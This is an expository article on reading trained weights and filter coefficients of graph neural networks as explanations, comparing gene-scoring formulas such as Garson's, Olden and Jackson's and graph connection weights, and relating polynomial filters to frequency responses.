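# Reading network weights and filter weights as explanations in graph convolutional models

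## What a graph convolution learns and what each weight can describe

Graph neural networks process data whose parts are linked, such as papers that cite one another or proteins that bind to one another. A graph convolutional model is a graph neural network that updates the values at each part by mixing in the values of its neighbours, the parts linked to it, much as an image network mixes nearby pixels. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers, until the outputs come close to known answers. The weights are then fixed, and anyone who has the model can read them.

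Researchers, especially in biology, use a model's weights to get more than predictions from it. They add up the absolute weights attached to each gene, rank the genes by total, and report the highest-ranked ones as candidate markers of a disease. This total is a weight-based score, which is a number computed from trained weights alone, without running the model on any data. What such a score can describe depends on where the weights are in the model. Some weights correspond to a gene, others to a type of measurement or a distance on the graph, and many don't correspond to anything that has a name.

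### Graphs and what their nodes stand for

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. If edges have strengths, these replace the 1s. The degree of a node is the number of its edges. Most models also need measurements at the nodes, called node features, which form a second matrix with a row per node and a column, or channel, per measured quantity. Many models add self-loops, which are edges from each node to itself. This changes $A$ to $\tilde A = A + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Without self-loops, a layer that sums over neighbours would lose the node's own value.

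Nodes represent different things in different applications. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, classified research papers by topic, so each node was a sample. The Cora dataset they used is a single graph of 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links, and each paper has 1,433 features that record its words.

In gene studies, the nodes are usually input variables. Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks*, predicted whether a patient's breast cancer would spread. Their graph had 6,888 genes as nodes and known protein interactions as edges. Each of the 969 patients had one expression value (a measure of the gene's activity) per node, and only these values differed between patients. A graph whose nodes are input variables and that all samples share is called a feature graph.

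Molecules fit neither pattern, because each molecule is its own graph with atoms as nodes. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) uses such data, among others. Atom 17 in one molecule does not correspond to atom 17 in the next, so no weight can belong to "atom 17", and a node score that holds across molecules makes no sense. Such a score does make sense on a feature graph, where node 17 is the same gene in every patient. Nodes in a citation network also keep their identity, but a node's score would describe one sample, not a variable.

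Yang and Chen (2025) point out in *MOTGNN* that the nodes in a model of molecular patient data can be genes or patients, and that several earlier models of cancer data run on networks of similar patients. A reader who wants gene scores from a model first has to check which of the two its nodes represent.

### Four places where the weights sit

The standard graph convolution of Kipf and Welling is

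$$H' = \sigma(\hat A H W).$$

$H$ holds the current features, with one row per node and one column per channel, and $H'$ holds the new ones. $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2}$ is the adjacency matrix with self-loops, rescaled by the node degrees in the diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ so that nodes with many edges do not dominate. $W$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

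The layer first multiplies by $\hat A$, which replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The graph alone determines the weights in that sum. The layer then multiplies by $W$, which recombines the channels in the same way at every node, so $W$ is called the shared weight matrix. It has a row for each input channel and a column for each output channel but no index for nodes, so renumbering the nodes does not change it.

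In the first layer of a Cora model, $W$ has 1,433 rows, and a row with large entries points to a word in the vocabulary, not to a paper. In a gene model with one expression value per gene, there is only one input channel, so the first-layer $W$ is a single row of numbers that every gene shares, and nobody can extract a gene ranking from it.

The one exception is when each node's features are a one-hot code (a 1 in a column reserved for that node and 0 everywhere else). The feature matrix is then the identity matrix, and row $i$ of $W$ belongs to node $i$. Kipf and Welling used such codes for their random graphs and for some of the nodes in the NELL knowledge graph. Even then, multiplying by $\hat A$ spreads each row over the node's neighbours.

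A polynomial filter puts learned numbers on the graph part instead. Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, start from

$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \theta_k L^k x,$$

where $x$ has one value per node, $y$ is the filtered version, $K$ is the number of terms, and $L = D - A$ is the graph Laplacian ($D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees). At each node, $Lx$ is the sum of the differences between that node's value and its neighbours' values. The learned numbers $\theta_k$ are filter coefficients. Since $L^k$ has zeros for all pairs of nodes more than $k$ edges apart, $\theta_k$ is the first coefficient that brings in nodes at distance $k$.

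It also touches everything nearer, though. Take three nodes in a row, $a$–$b$–$c$, and three coefficients. Working out the powers of $L$ gives

$$y_a = (\theta_0 + \theta_1 + 2\theta_2)\,x_a - (\theta_1 + 3\theta_2)\,x_b + \theta_2\,x_c.$$

The coefficient for "distance two" applies to $x_c$ with a factor of one and to the direct neighbour $x_b$ with a factor of three, so each coefficient corresponds only roughly to a neighbourhood distance.

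There can also be many coefficients, because Defferrard and colleagues give every pair of input and output channels its own set. In their network for handwritten digits, the second graph layer turns 32 channels into 64, which makes 2,048 sets. For speed, they also replace the plain powers of $L$ with Chebyshev polynomials, whose coefficients are not the $\theta_k$ above. Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*, learn a single coefficient per power of $\hat A$ for the whole model. This makes the coefficients far simpler to read, and they call the result easy to interpret for that reason. The coefficients also determine the filter's frequency response, meaning how strongly it passes smooth and rapidly varying signals.

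Kipf and Welling derived their layer by cutting the polynomial off after its first power and tying the two remaining coefficients together, leaving no separate coefficient to interpret as the effect of distance.

Kong and Yu (2018), in *A graph-embedded deep feedforward network for disease outcome classification and feature selection*, took a different route for gene data:

$$H_1 = \sigma(X(W \odot \tilde A) + b).$$

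The matrix $X$ now has one row per patient and one column per gene, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $W$ has a row and a column for every gene, and multiplying it by $\tilde A$ sets an entry to zero wherever the feature graph has no edge. The output $H_1$ has one hidden unit per gene, and $W_{ju}$ is the weight from gene $j$ to the hidden unit of gene $u$. Kong and Yu applied this graph-masked layer to 9,211 genes in 707 breast cancer patients. A full matrix would have about 85 million weights, but the mask leaves one per gene and two per edge (one in each direction).

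Strictly speaking, this is hardly a convolution, since no two nodes share a weight. Kong and Yu offered it as an alternative to convolution, which they thought was hard to define on gene networks, where a few genes have very many neighbours and most have few. Later papers still class it as a graph neural network. Node scores are possible because the weights are not shared. In *engGNN*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score a gene by graph connection weights (GCW), which add the absolute weights attached to the gene and to its hidden unit. In their own analysis, Kong and Yu instead raised each gene's expression by a small proportion, such as 5%, and recorded how much the predicted probability changed.

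What remains is the readout, the last step from learned features to class scores. For a model that classifies whole graphs, a common form is

$$s_c = \sum_k v_{kc} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H_{ik} \right) + b_c.$$

The readout averages each channel $k$ over all $N$ nodes, multiplies each average by a weight $v_{kc}$, and adds the products and an offset $b_c$ to get the score $s_c$ for class $c$. A large $v_{kc}$ means that channel $k$ is influential for that class. But channel $k$ is a mixture produced by the earlier layers, and it seldom matches anything we have a name for.

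A weight can be tied to a data type if the designer keeps groups of channels separate. Yang and Chen run separate networks on DNA methylation, gene expression and microRNA data and join the outputs only at the end. They then sum the absolute weights leading from each block of outputs into the final network, and report each block's share of the total as the importance of that data type. Weights can also be tied to individual nodes if the readout gives each node its own weights instead of averaging over nodes, and all samples share one feature graph.

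| Weights | How many | What they can rank | What they cannot rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight matrix, $W$ in $\hat A H W$ | One per pair of input and output channels | Feature channels, such as words | Nodes, unless each node has its own one-hot channel |
| Filter coefficients, $\theta_k$ | One per power of the graph operator, often for every pair of channels | Neighbourhood distances, roughly | Single nodes or edges |
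| Graph-masked weights, $W \odot \tilde A$ | One per direction of each edge, one per self-loop | Edges, and nodes after summing | Distances beyond one edge |
| Readout weights, $v_{kc}$ | One per learned channel and class | Learned channels, or named blocks of them | Input features, unless a channel keeps to one of them |

### Numbers that look like weights

Several other quantities turn up in explanations of graph models under names that suggest weights. The most common are attention values. In the model of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, node $i$ adds up its neighbours' features with factors

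$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf a^{\top}[W h_i \,\Vert\, W h_j])\big).$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the features of the two nodes, $\Vert$ joins two vectors end to end, LeakyReLU is a nonlinear function that shrinks negative numbers, and the softmax makes the attention values $\alpha_{ij}$ around node $i$ add up to one. The weights are $W$ and $\mathbf a$. An attention value is not a weight, because it changes with the node features. Each edge has a separate attention value for every parallel "head" in every layer. As a baseline, *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) averages these values over layers and heads to get one number per edge.

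Yang and Chen write attention as $(W_{\text{attention}} \odot A)X$ and the graph-masked layer as $X(W \odot \tilde A)$, which makes the two designs easy to confuse. The attention matrix multiplies $X$ from the left, so it mixes samples, and the model recomputes it from the data. The masked layer's matrix multiplies $X$ from the right, so it mixes genes, and it is the same for every patient.

Activations, the values in $H$ while the model runs, depend on the input as well as the weights. Class activation maps, which are popular in brain imaging, multiply readout weights by activations to show which places in a scan raised the score for a class. These maps are therefore only partly a reading of the weights, and they differ from scan to scan.

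Ying and colleagues compute another kind of weight after training. They freeze the model, place a mask $\sigma(M)$ over the adjacency matrix, and run a second optimisation to find the mask that best preserves the prediction in question while staying small. The formula, $A \odot \sigma(M)$, resembles the graph-masked layer, but $M$ was not used to train the model. Its values depend on the penalty for large masks as well as on the model.

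Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, use the standard distinction between local explanations, which concern one sample, and global explanations, which concern how the model works in general. Weight-based scores are global, so a model that predicts metastasis has one GCW list for all patients, whether the top gene is silent or highly active in them. To explain each patient's prediction separately, Chereda and colleagues traced it back through the network and divided it among the genes, in shares that add up to the model's output. Of the 75 imaging studies that Munroe and colleagues review, four appear under weight analysis and fifteen under class activation maps.

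### Two meanings of "important"

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes global techniques as explaining either the whole model or the process that generated the data, so even a global score can be interpreted in two ways. Calling a gene important can mean that the trained model uses it, or that it is related to the disease regardless of what any model does with it.

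Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate such meanings by asking in each case what it would take for a feature to have no importance at all. In the model sense, the prediction function must give the same output whatever value the feature takes. In the statistical sense, the feature and the outcome must be independent, and that is a fact about the population with no model in it. (A stricter statistical version asks only whether the feature adds anything once all the others are known. A gene with an exact duplicate in the data fails that test however closely it tracks the disease.)

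*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how explaining a model can differ from explaining the data. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. A method that follows the model correctly gives body mass index an importance of zero, since the model never receives it. A method that follows the correlations in the data gives it some importance, which is also reasonable because body mass index is correlated with the inputs the model uses. Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responded to, while a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model.

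Trained weights are part of the model, so reading them bears most directly on the first meaning. Ying and colleagues give the intuition that an unimportant feature's weights end up close to zero. Inferring that a feature is unimportant is safe when all its weights are exactly zero. In a graph-masked network, gene $j$ reaches the later layers only through row $j$ of $W \odot \tilde A$, so if that whole row is zero, the output cannot depend on the gene. But ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, and a row of moderate weights may lead into hidden units that have no effect on the output.

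Researchers mostly use the scores in a way that requires the second meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no direct meaning, but argue that the ranking identifies the most influential genes and can guide biological interpretation. This inference from the model to the disease needs its own support, because a model can make good use of an input that has no association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular attribution methods systematically assign importance to such inputs. Finding a drug target requires more than a real association. Raskutti and colleagues treat causal importance as a separate notion, under which changing the feature must change the outcome. A gene whose activity rises only as a result of the tumour would fail that test, even if it predicted the tumour very well.

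## Scoring genes and other nodes by their first-layer weights

The weights in a graph-masked layer belong to named genes, so anyone with the trained model can rank the genes by adding up their weights. Researchers have reasonable grounds for doing this. Kong (2020), in *Network-Based Machine Learning Methods for Omics Data*, argues that the size of the weights attached to a gene's hidden unit directly reflects how much the gene contributes to the classification. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Embedding Deep Learning Guides Microbial Biomarkers' Identification*, applied the same kind of network to gut bacteria, on the premise that a neural network's connection weights contain whatever it has learned. On that view, the weights are the explanation, and other methods only get at them indirectly.

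Reading weights also takes very little computation. In the preprint of their 2018 paper, Kong and Yu estimated derivatives by perturbing one gene at a time, which takes 9,211 extra runs over the test patients. Adding up weights takes one pass through two layers and needs no patient data. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*, which uses a weight-based score from 1991, gives the lack of additional training as the key advantage. Yang and Chen complain that explanations computed after training, such as removing features one at a time, take a lot of computation and may be unstable. A weight-based score needs no second model to explain the first, and two people who apply the same formula to the same weights get the same list.

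### Shares and signed products

The 1991 score is Garson's, for networks with a single hidden layer. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* gives the reasoning: an input with larger weights passes on a stronger signal, and so matters more to the model. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ the weight from that unit to the output. Garson's score is

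$$G_i = \sum_j \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{kj}|}\,|v_j|,$$

divided by its total over all inputs to give percentages. Each hidden unit has an amount of importance $|v_j|$ to hand out, and the inputs split it in proportion to their absolute weights. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses the equation in this form to compare six inputs.

A small example shows how this score and the later ones behave. Three genes form a path A–B–C, and each has a self-loop, so the graph-masked layer has seven weights. Each hidden unit also has one weight leading to a single unit in the next layer.

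| | To A's hidden unit | To B's hidden unit | To C's hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From gene A | 0.5 | 0.2 | no edge |
| From gene B | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From gene C | no edge | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| From the hidden unit to the next layer | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Gene A's hidden unit has an importance of 1.0. Five eighths of this goes to gene A and three eighths to gene B. Dividing the importance of the other two units in the same way and converting to percentages gives 41.7% for A, 35.8% for B and 22.5% for C.

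Olden and Jackson proposed a different score in 2002, which multiplies the two weights on each route to the output and adds the products with their signs:

$$O_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Gene A now scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, gene B scores −0.30 + 0.20 − 0.02 = −0.12, and gene C scores −0.30 − 0.04 = −0.34. Gene B drops from second place to last by magnitude because its routes push the output in opposite directions and mostly cancel. Garson's absolute values hide this cancellation, as well as whether an input raises or lowers the output.

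If the hidden units are linear, the output is $0.60x_A - 0.12x_B - 0.34x_C$ plus a constant, so the signed-product scores are ordinary regression coefficients. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* draws this parallel. Most networks are not linear, though. In the common design where a hidden unit outputs zero whenever its total is negative, some patients will have B's unit switched off, and for them the coefficients become 0.50, −0.32 and −0.04. Gene B matters more than gene C in those patients and less in the others, so a single score per gene can't describe both groups.

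There is evidence that signed products work. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* tested several scores on simulated data where the true ranking was known. Olden and Jackson's method, which uses signed products, reached an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the others. Garson's method came last, even though ecologists used it most. Both methods have nevertheless spread well beyond ecology. *Detecting SNP markers discriminating horse breeds by deep learning* uses both to pick out genetic markers. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applies the signed method to gene activity and blood pressure, while noting that no method for scoring inputs is a gold standard.

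### Graph connection weights

Kong and Yu call their model the graph-embedded deep feedforward network, or GEDFN. The journal version of their paper introduced graph connection weights, a score that Kong describes as analogous to Olden and Jackson's. In the notation used so far for graph-masked layers, where $W_{kj}$ is the weight from gene $k$ to the hidden unit of gene $j$, it is

$$s_j = \gamma_j \sum_k |W_{kj}| + \sum_m |V_{jm}|, \qquad \gamma_j = \min\!\left(\frac{c}{d_j},\,1\right).$$

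The first sum runs over the edges of the feature graph that lead into gene $j$'s hidden unit. The weight $V_{jm}$ connects that hidden unit to unit $m$ of the next layer, and $d_j$ counts the gene's connections, including its self-loop. The constant $c$ limits the influence of genes with very many connections.

With $\gamma$ equal to 1, gene A in the example scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.8. Gene B scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7, and gene C scores 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5.

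Kong sets $c$ to 50. A gene with 200 connections then has $\gamma = 0.25$, and its first sum comes to 50 times its average absolute weight, as if it had exactly 50 connections. Nothing changes below the limit, so a gene with 40 connections still adds up 40 weights where another gene adds up two. Zhu and colleagues reproduce the formula and keep $c = 50$ for a network of 736 microbes and 18,034 links. The average microbe there has 49 neighbours, so the limit starts to apply to quite ordinary nodes. (Their paper presented the score as its own proposal. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Corrigendum*, added the missing citations and acknowledged that the approach is based on Kong and Yu's.)

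The second sum has a fixed number of terms, which the designer chooses for reasons other than scoring. Kong's next layer has 64 units, so the score for a gene with three neighbours adds four weights from the graph-masked layer and 64 from the layer after it.

Graph connection weights resemble Olden and Jackson's score less than the name suggests. They drop the signs and add the weights of the two layers, whereas the older score multiplies them. As a result, a large weight into a hidden unit counts in full even if that unit has almost no effect on later layers. The good result for signed products on simulated data is therefore no evidence for graph connection weights, which need their own tests.

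A more basic problem is that each edge weight belongs to two genes, the one the edge comes from and the one it leads to, and the score credits only the second. In the example, the largest weight on gene C's expression is −0.6, and it counts towards gene B. If all three weights from gene B were set to zero, the output could no longer depend on gene B's expression, but gene B would still score 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.3, well ahead of gene C with 0.4.

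Kong and Yu's assumptions partly justify this way of scoring genes. They assume that neighbouring genes are statistically dependent and that the true predictors of the outcome sit together in the graph. If so, it makes sense to credit gene B for a hidden unit that collects useful signals from the genes around it. But the score then describes gene B's neighbourhood, so someone planning an experiment on gene B alone could easily misread it.

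It is also slightly unclear which weights the formula sums. Kong describes them as the weights of the hidden unit, meaning the incoming ones. But where the thesis writes out the layer unit by unit, the first index stands for the hidden unit, and under that convention the formula would sum a gene's outgoing weights. The scores in the example would then be 1.7, 1.3 and 1.0, which keeps the genes in the same order but doubles gene C's score.

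Kong and Yu also lost some information by moving from derivatives to weights. The preprint's derivatives had signs, so in the largest group of top-ranked genes they could separate 34 genes whose higher expression pushed the prediction towards one tumour type from 27 that pushed it away. They couldn't make that distinction with absolute weights. Zhu and colleagues mention that the score also ignores each hidden unit's offset, which helps determine when the unit switches on. They left it out because including it would bring in the nonlinear part of the network and make the problem much harder.

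### How later models changed the sum

GEDFN needs a feature graph, and a known protein network may have little to do with the disease being studied. *forgeNet* (Kong and Yu, 2019) builds the graph from the data instead. It first trains a large set of decision trees to predict the outcome. Each tree splits the patients by the value of one gene, then repeatedly splits the resulting groups by other genes. When a tree splits on one gene directly after another, forgeNet draws an arrow between the two. The union of all the trees becomes the feature graph of a graph-masked network.

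Because the edges are directed, Kong and Yu score a gene by adding its outgoing, incoming and next-layer weights, with no limit for genes with many connections. They explain the change by saying that connections in the original GEDFN were symmetric. Its edges were symmetric, but its weights could differ by direction. In the example, the weight from A to B is 0.2 and the weight from B to A is −0.3.

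In this design, a gene that no tree used is absent from the network, so much of the gene selection happens before anyone reads a weight. On breast cancer data with 16,027 genes, the graphs from one kind of tree model, the random forest, kept about 9,000 genes on average, while those from another, gradient boosting, kept 428.

MOTGNN, the model of Yang and Chen, builds one such graph for each type of molecular data and ignores the direction of the arrows. It scores a feature by summing the absolute values of its outgoing weights in the first layer, without incoming or next-layer weights. This score best fits the phrase "the feature's own weights", and a feature whose weights are all zero scores zero. However, the score contains no information about what the rest of the network does with a hidden unit.

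engGNN, from Yang and colleagues, runs two graph-masked networks side by side, one on a published gene network and one on a graph from decision trees. It adds outgoing and incoming weights in each and then adds the two results. A self-loop is both outgoing and incoming, so it counts twice.

Applied to the same seven first-layer weights, the formulas disagree about which gene matters most:

| Score | What it adds up | A | B | C |
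|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garson | Shares of absolute weights | 41.7% | 35.8% | 22.5% |
| Olden and Jackson | Signed products | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.34 |
| GCW in GEDFN | Incoming and next-layer | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| forgeNet | Outgoing, incoming and next-layer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| MOTGNN | Outgoing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| engGNN, one graph | Outgoing and incoming | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Gene A ranks first under GCW and last under MOTGNN's score. The choice of formula can therefore decide the ranking, even if we accept the weights as the explanation, though an example with three genes and invented weights doesn't show how often this happens in practice. None of the four graph papers derives its sum from a definition of importance.

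engGNN's sum has another consequence. Its published network for brain tissue has 22,372 genes and about 12.1 million edges, or roughly 1,080 neighbours per gene. Graphs from decision trees are usually far sparser, with only two or three edges per node in Yang and Chen's models. Unless the weights in the published network are very much smaller, that network will supply most of each gene's total, and the tree-based graph will have little say in the ranking.

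All four models also depend on the scale of the inputs. Kong requires every gene to have the same mean and spread before training so that the weights are comparable, and Yang and colleagues do the same. Yang and Chen instead rescale each data type to the range from 0 to 1.

MOTGNN also scores whole data types by their shares of the absolute weights leading into the final network. In colorectal cancer, gene expression had the largest share, about 42%. In brain and stomach tumours, expression and DNA methylation (chemical tags that affect gene activity) each had between 35% and 37%. MicroRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, had between 24% and 29% in all three cancers. An even split would be 33%, so the differences are modest apart from the 42%. Yang and Chen interpret them as real differences in how informative the data types are, but they don't compare the shares with the change in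 accuracy when a data type is left out.

### How well these models predict

The case for reading weights directly depends on the models being accurate, because a ranking from a model that predicts badly would be of little interest. The papers mostly report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The last column below shows the best competitor, excluding variants of the model itself.

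| Model and task | Samples | Features | AUC | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEDFN, estrogen receptor status in breast cancer | 707 | 9,211 | 0.945 | 0.940, lasso regression |
| GEDFN, five-year survival in kidney cancer | 537 | 8,630 | 0.743 | 0.698, lasso regression |
| GEDFN, inflammatory bowel disease from gut microbes | 973 | 736 | 0.843 | 0.834, Deep Forest |
| forgeNet, three-year survival in breast cancer | 506 | 16,027 | 0.742 | 0.691, gradient boosting |
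| forgeNet, the same from microRNAs | 424 | 310 | 0.637 | 0.571, lasso regression |
| MOTGNN, colon or rectal tumour | 332 | 4,420 | 0.969 | 0.964, gradient boosting |
| MOTGNN, grade of brain tumour | 524 | 4,548 | 0.777 | 0.764, random forest |
| MOTGNN, type of stomach tumour | 371 | 4,507 | 0.712 | 0.694, standard graph convolution |
| engGNN, Alzheimer's disease from blood | 734 | 22,372 | 0.855 | 0.846, random forest |

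Lasso regression is a linear model that sets most of its coefficients to zero, and Deep Forest stacks random forests in layers. The graph-masked model performs best in every row, but most of the margins are small, and the larger ones are uncertain. For breast cancer survival, forgeNet leads by 0.051, but its AUC had a standard deviation of 0.066 across the five test splits.

Still, using a model with readable weights doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Yang and Chen tested this fairly directly by replacing the graph-masked layer with a standard graph convolution, whose shared weight matrix can't rank genes. The AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.928 for colon and rectal tumours, and by 0.013 and 0.026 for the other two tasks.

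The benefit of the graph is less clear. Yang and colleagues found that a neural network using only the published brain network reached 0.841 on the Alzheimer's data, about the same as the 0.843 of an ordinary neural network with no graph. The gain came from the tree-based graph, which reached 0.852 on its own. If the published brain network does supply most of each gene's score, the ranking depends mainly on a graph that did not improve the result.

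Accuracy also doesn't single out one list of genes. GEDFN and lasso regression predict estrogen receptor status almost equally accurately. Kong compared the top 1% of GEDFN's genes (92 genes) with 89 genes from lasso regression and 92 from a random forest guided by the gene network. Sixty-nine of GEDFN's genes were on neither of the other lists. Several sets of genes can evidently support the same predictions, so a good AUC can't show that the genes on a particular list cause the disease.

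### The genes and microbes at the top

The 92 genes that Kong picked with GEDFN, after averaging the scores over ten training runs, include several well-known cancer genes, such as *TP53*, *EGFR* and *AKT1*. They don't include *ESR1*, although they do include *ESR2*, the gene for a second estrogen receptor. Doctors determine a breast tumour's estrogen receptor status mainly by testing for the protein that *ESR1* encodes. One would therefore expect *ESR1* to be near the top of any list for this task, so either the model relied on other genes instead or the score failed to reflect how much the model used *ESR1*.

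For kidney cancer survival, the top 1% contained 86 genes, 30 of which were also on the breast cancer list. Kong finds this unsurprising, since both datasets come from tumours. But one model predicted a receptor and the other predicted survival, and both used the same protein network. The shared network could produce this overlap by itself if the score favours genes in certain positions in it.

Yang and Chen report their top 30 features for colorectal cancer, ten from each data type. The ranking covers only the roughly 350 of 4,420 features that the decision trees had kept. They single out *SFRP4*, citing studies that found it overexpressed in tumour tissue and chemically altered early in the disease. These studies offer less support than it appears, because every sample was a tumour and the model had to tell colon tumours from rectal ones. A gene that separates tumours from healthy tissue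 need not help with that. *HOXB13*, *HOXC6* and *HOXD9*, also on the list, seem easier to explain, because they belong to a family of genes that sets positions along the body in the embryo, and colon and rectal tumours occur at different positions in the gut.

Zhu and colleagues' top 20 microbes for inflammatory bowel disease include *Neisseria* and *Fusobacterium*, which earlier work had found to be more common in Crohn's disease, and several groups it had found to be less common. The researchers caution that there is no agreed list of microbial markers for the disease and that the findings need further experiments.

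They also checked whether the top-ranked microbes were useful to other classifiers. A support vector machine reached an F1-score of 0.858 with GEDFN's top 20 microbes and 0.806 with the top 20 from a random forest. (The F1-score combines the share of patients found with the share of positive predictions that were correct.) This comparison overstates GEDFN's advantage, because the support vector machine was apparently labelling everyone as ill when it used the random forest's microbes. It found every patient, and 67.5% of its positive predictions were correct, which is exactly the proportion of patients in the data. With Deep Forest as the classifier, GEDFN's microbes were ahead by 0.049 for the top 20 and behind by 0.005 for the top 25. The high-scoring microbes therefore carry information about the disease, but not clearly more than those chosen by a method that doesn't use network weights.

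The published results for forgeNet and engGNN mainly concern biological functions common among the top genes, such as protein stability in breast cancer and calcium signalling in Alzheimer's disease.

### One weight per edge in brain imaging

Brain researchers also read one learned weight per edge, but they use it to rank the connections themselves. Functional MRI tracks the blood oxygen level in each brain region over time, and a spatio-temporal graph network treats each region at each time point as a node. Edges join different regions at the same time point, or a region to itself at the next time point.

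*Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolution for Resting-State fMRI Analysis* (2020) adds an edge-importance matrix $M$ to such a network, with a row and a column for each region. When the network updates region $i$, it multiplies the contribution of each neighbouring region by the matching entry in row $i$ of $M$. Training sets these entries along with the other weights. After training they are the same for every person and scan, so $M$ is a set of weights, unlike attention values, which vary with the input. A large $M_{ij}$ marks the link between regions $i$ and $j$ as important for the classification.

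The designers made $M$ positive and symmetric because an earlier version of the idea usually produced matrices they found hard to interpret, with negative entries, different values in the two directions and different values in each layer. Their constraints avoid two of the problems that came up with genes. All entries are positive, so no signs can be lost, and each pair of regions has one number, so there is no need to choose between incoming and outgoing weights. But the matrix can't represent a connection that works in only one direction. It couldn't represent the three-gene network above, since A→B and B→A would have to be the same positive number.

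Scoring every edge is also less helpful when there are very many edges. *Spatial-Temporal DAG Convolutional Networks for End-to-End Joint Effective Connectivity Learning* (2023) objects that the graphs earlier brain models learned, like the correlation matrices they replaced, connect every region to every other. With 100 regions, that makes 4,950 pairs. The paper argues that such a graph lacks biological interpretability because it doesn't reflect the brain's effective connectivity, meaning which regions influence which others.

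## Reading the coefficients and shapes of graph filters

Scoring genes takes a separate weight for every gene, and the scores add up only some of a network's weights. A graph filter can be far smaller. Chien and colleagues' GPR-GNN first turns each node's own features into a score for every class, then combines these scores over neighbourhoods using eleven learned coefficients. No other step uses the edges, so these coefficients fully describe how the model uses the graph, which is the main attraction of reading filters. Interpreting the coefficients takes some algebra.

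### From coefficients to a frequency response

Some patterns of values on a graph keep their shape when a filter acts on them and only grow or shrink. These are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, the vectors $u_i$ for which $L u_i = \lambda_i u_i$. If $L = D - A$ and $u_i$ has length one, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_i = u_i^{\top} L u_i = \sum_{\text{edges } (a,b)} \big(u_i(a) - u_i(b)\big)^2 .$$

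A small eigenvalue means that neighbours have nearly equal values, and a large one means that values change sharply across edges. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), like most of the field, therefore treats the eigenvalues as frequencies. Most models use the normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, which adjusts for node degrees and keeps every eigenvalue between 0 and 2.

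Any signal $x$ is a sum of eigenvectors, $x = \sum_i \hat x_i u_i$ with $\hat x_i = u_i^{\top} x$. Multiplying by $L$ a total of $k$ times multiplies the $i$-th part by $\lambda_i^k$, so a polynomial filter gives

$$\sum_k \theta_k L^k x = \sum_i h(\lambda_i)\, \hat x_i u_i, \qquad h(\lambda) = \sum_k \theta_k \lambda^k .$$

The function $h$ is the frequency response. It gives the factor by which the filter multiplies each pattern.

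For example, the Laplacian $L$ of a graph with two nodes joined by one edge has two eigenvectors, the smooth pattern $(1, 1)$ with eigenvalue 0 and the contrast $(1, -1)$ with eigenvalue 2. The signal $(5, 3)$ is four times the first plus one times the second. Averaging the two nodes gives $(4, 4)$. This is the filter $I - \tfrac{1}{2}L$, whose response $1 - \lambda/2$ is 1 for the smooth pattern and 0 for the contrast. Taking half the difference between each node and its neighbor gives $(1, -1)$. This is the filter $\tfrac{1}{2}L$, whose response $\lambda/2$ is 0 for the smooth pattern and 1 for the contrast. Engineers call the first filter low-pass and the second high-pass.

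Suppose each node's value is a noisy clue to its class. If two neighbours share a class, averaging their values combines two clues to the same answer. If they belong to opposite classes, averaging cancels the clues, while taking the difference preserves them. A graph is homophilic when neighbours tend to share a label and heterophilic when their labels tend to differ. Researchers therefore expect a low-pass filter on homophilic graphs and a high-pass filter on heterophilic ones, and they often infer the kind of graph from the shape of a learned filter.

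In many models, the filter is a polynomial in the normalised adjacency matrix instead. The eigenvalues of this matrix are $\mu = 1 - \lambda$, so the smooth end of the range is $\mu = 1$. *SPR* (2026) uses this conversion to plot filters directly from trained coefficients. The same curve can have quite different coefficients in different polynomial bases, and *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) treats the basis as a choice of parametrisation.

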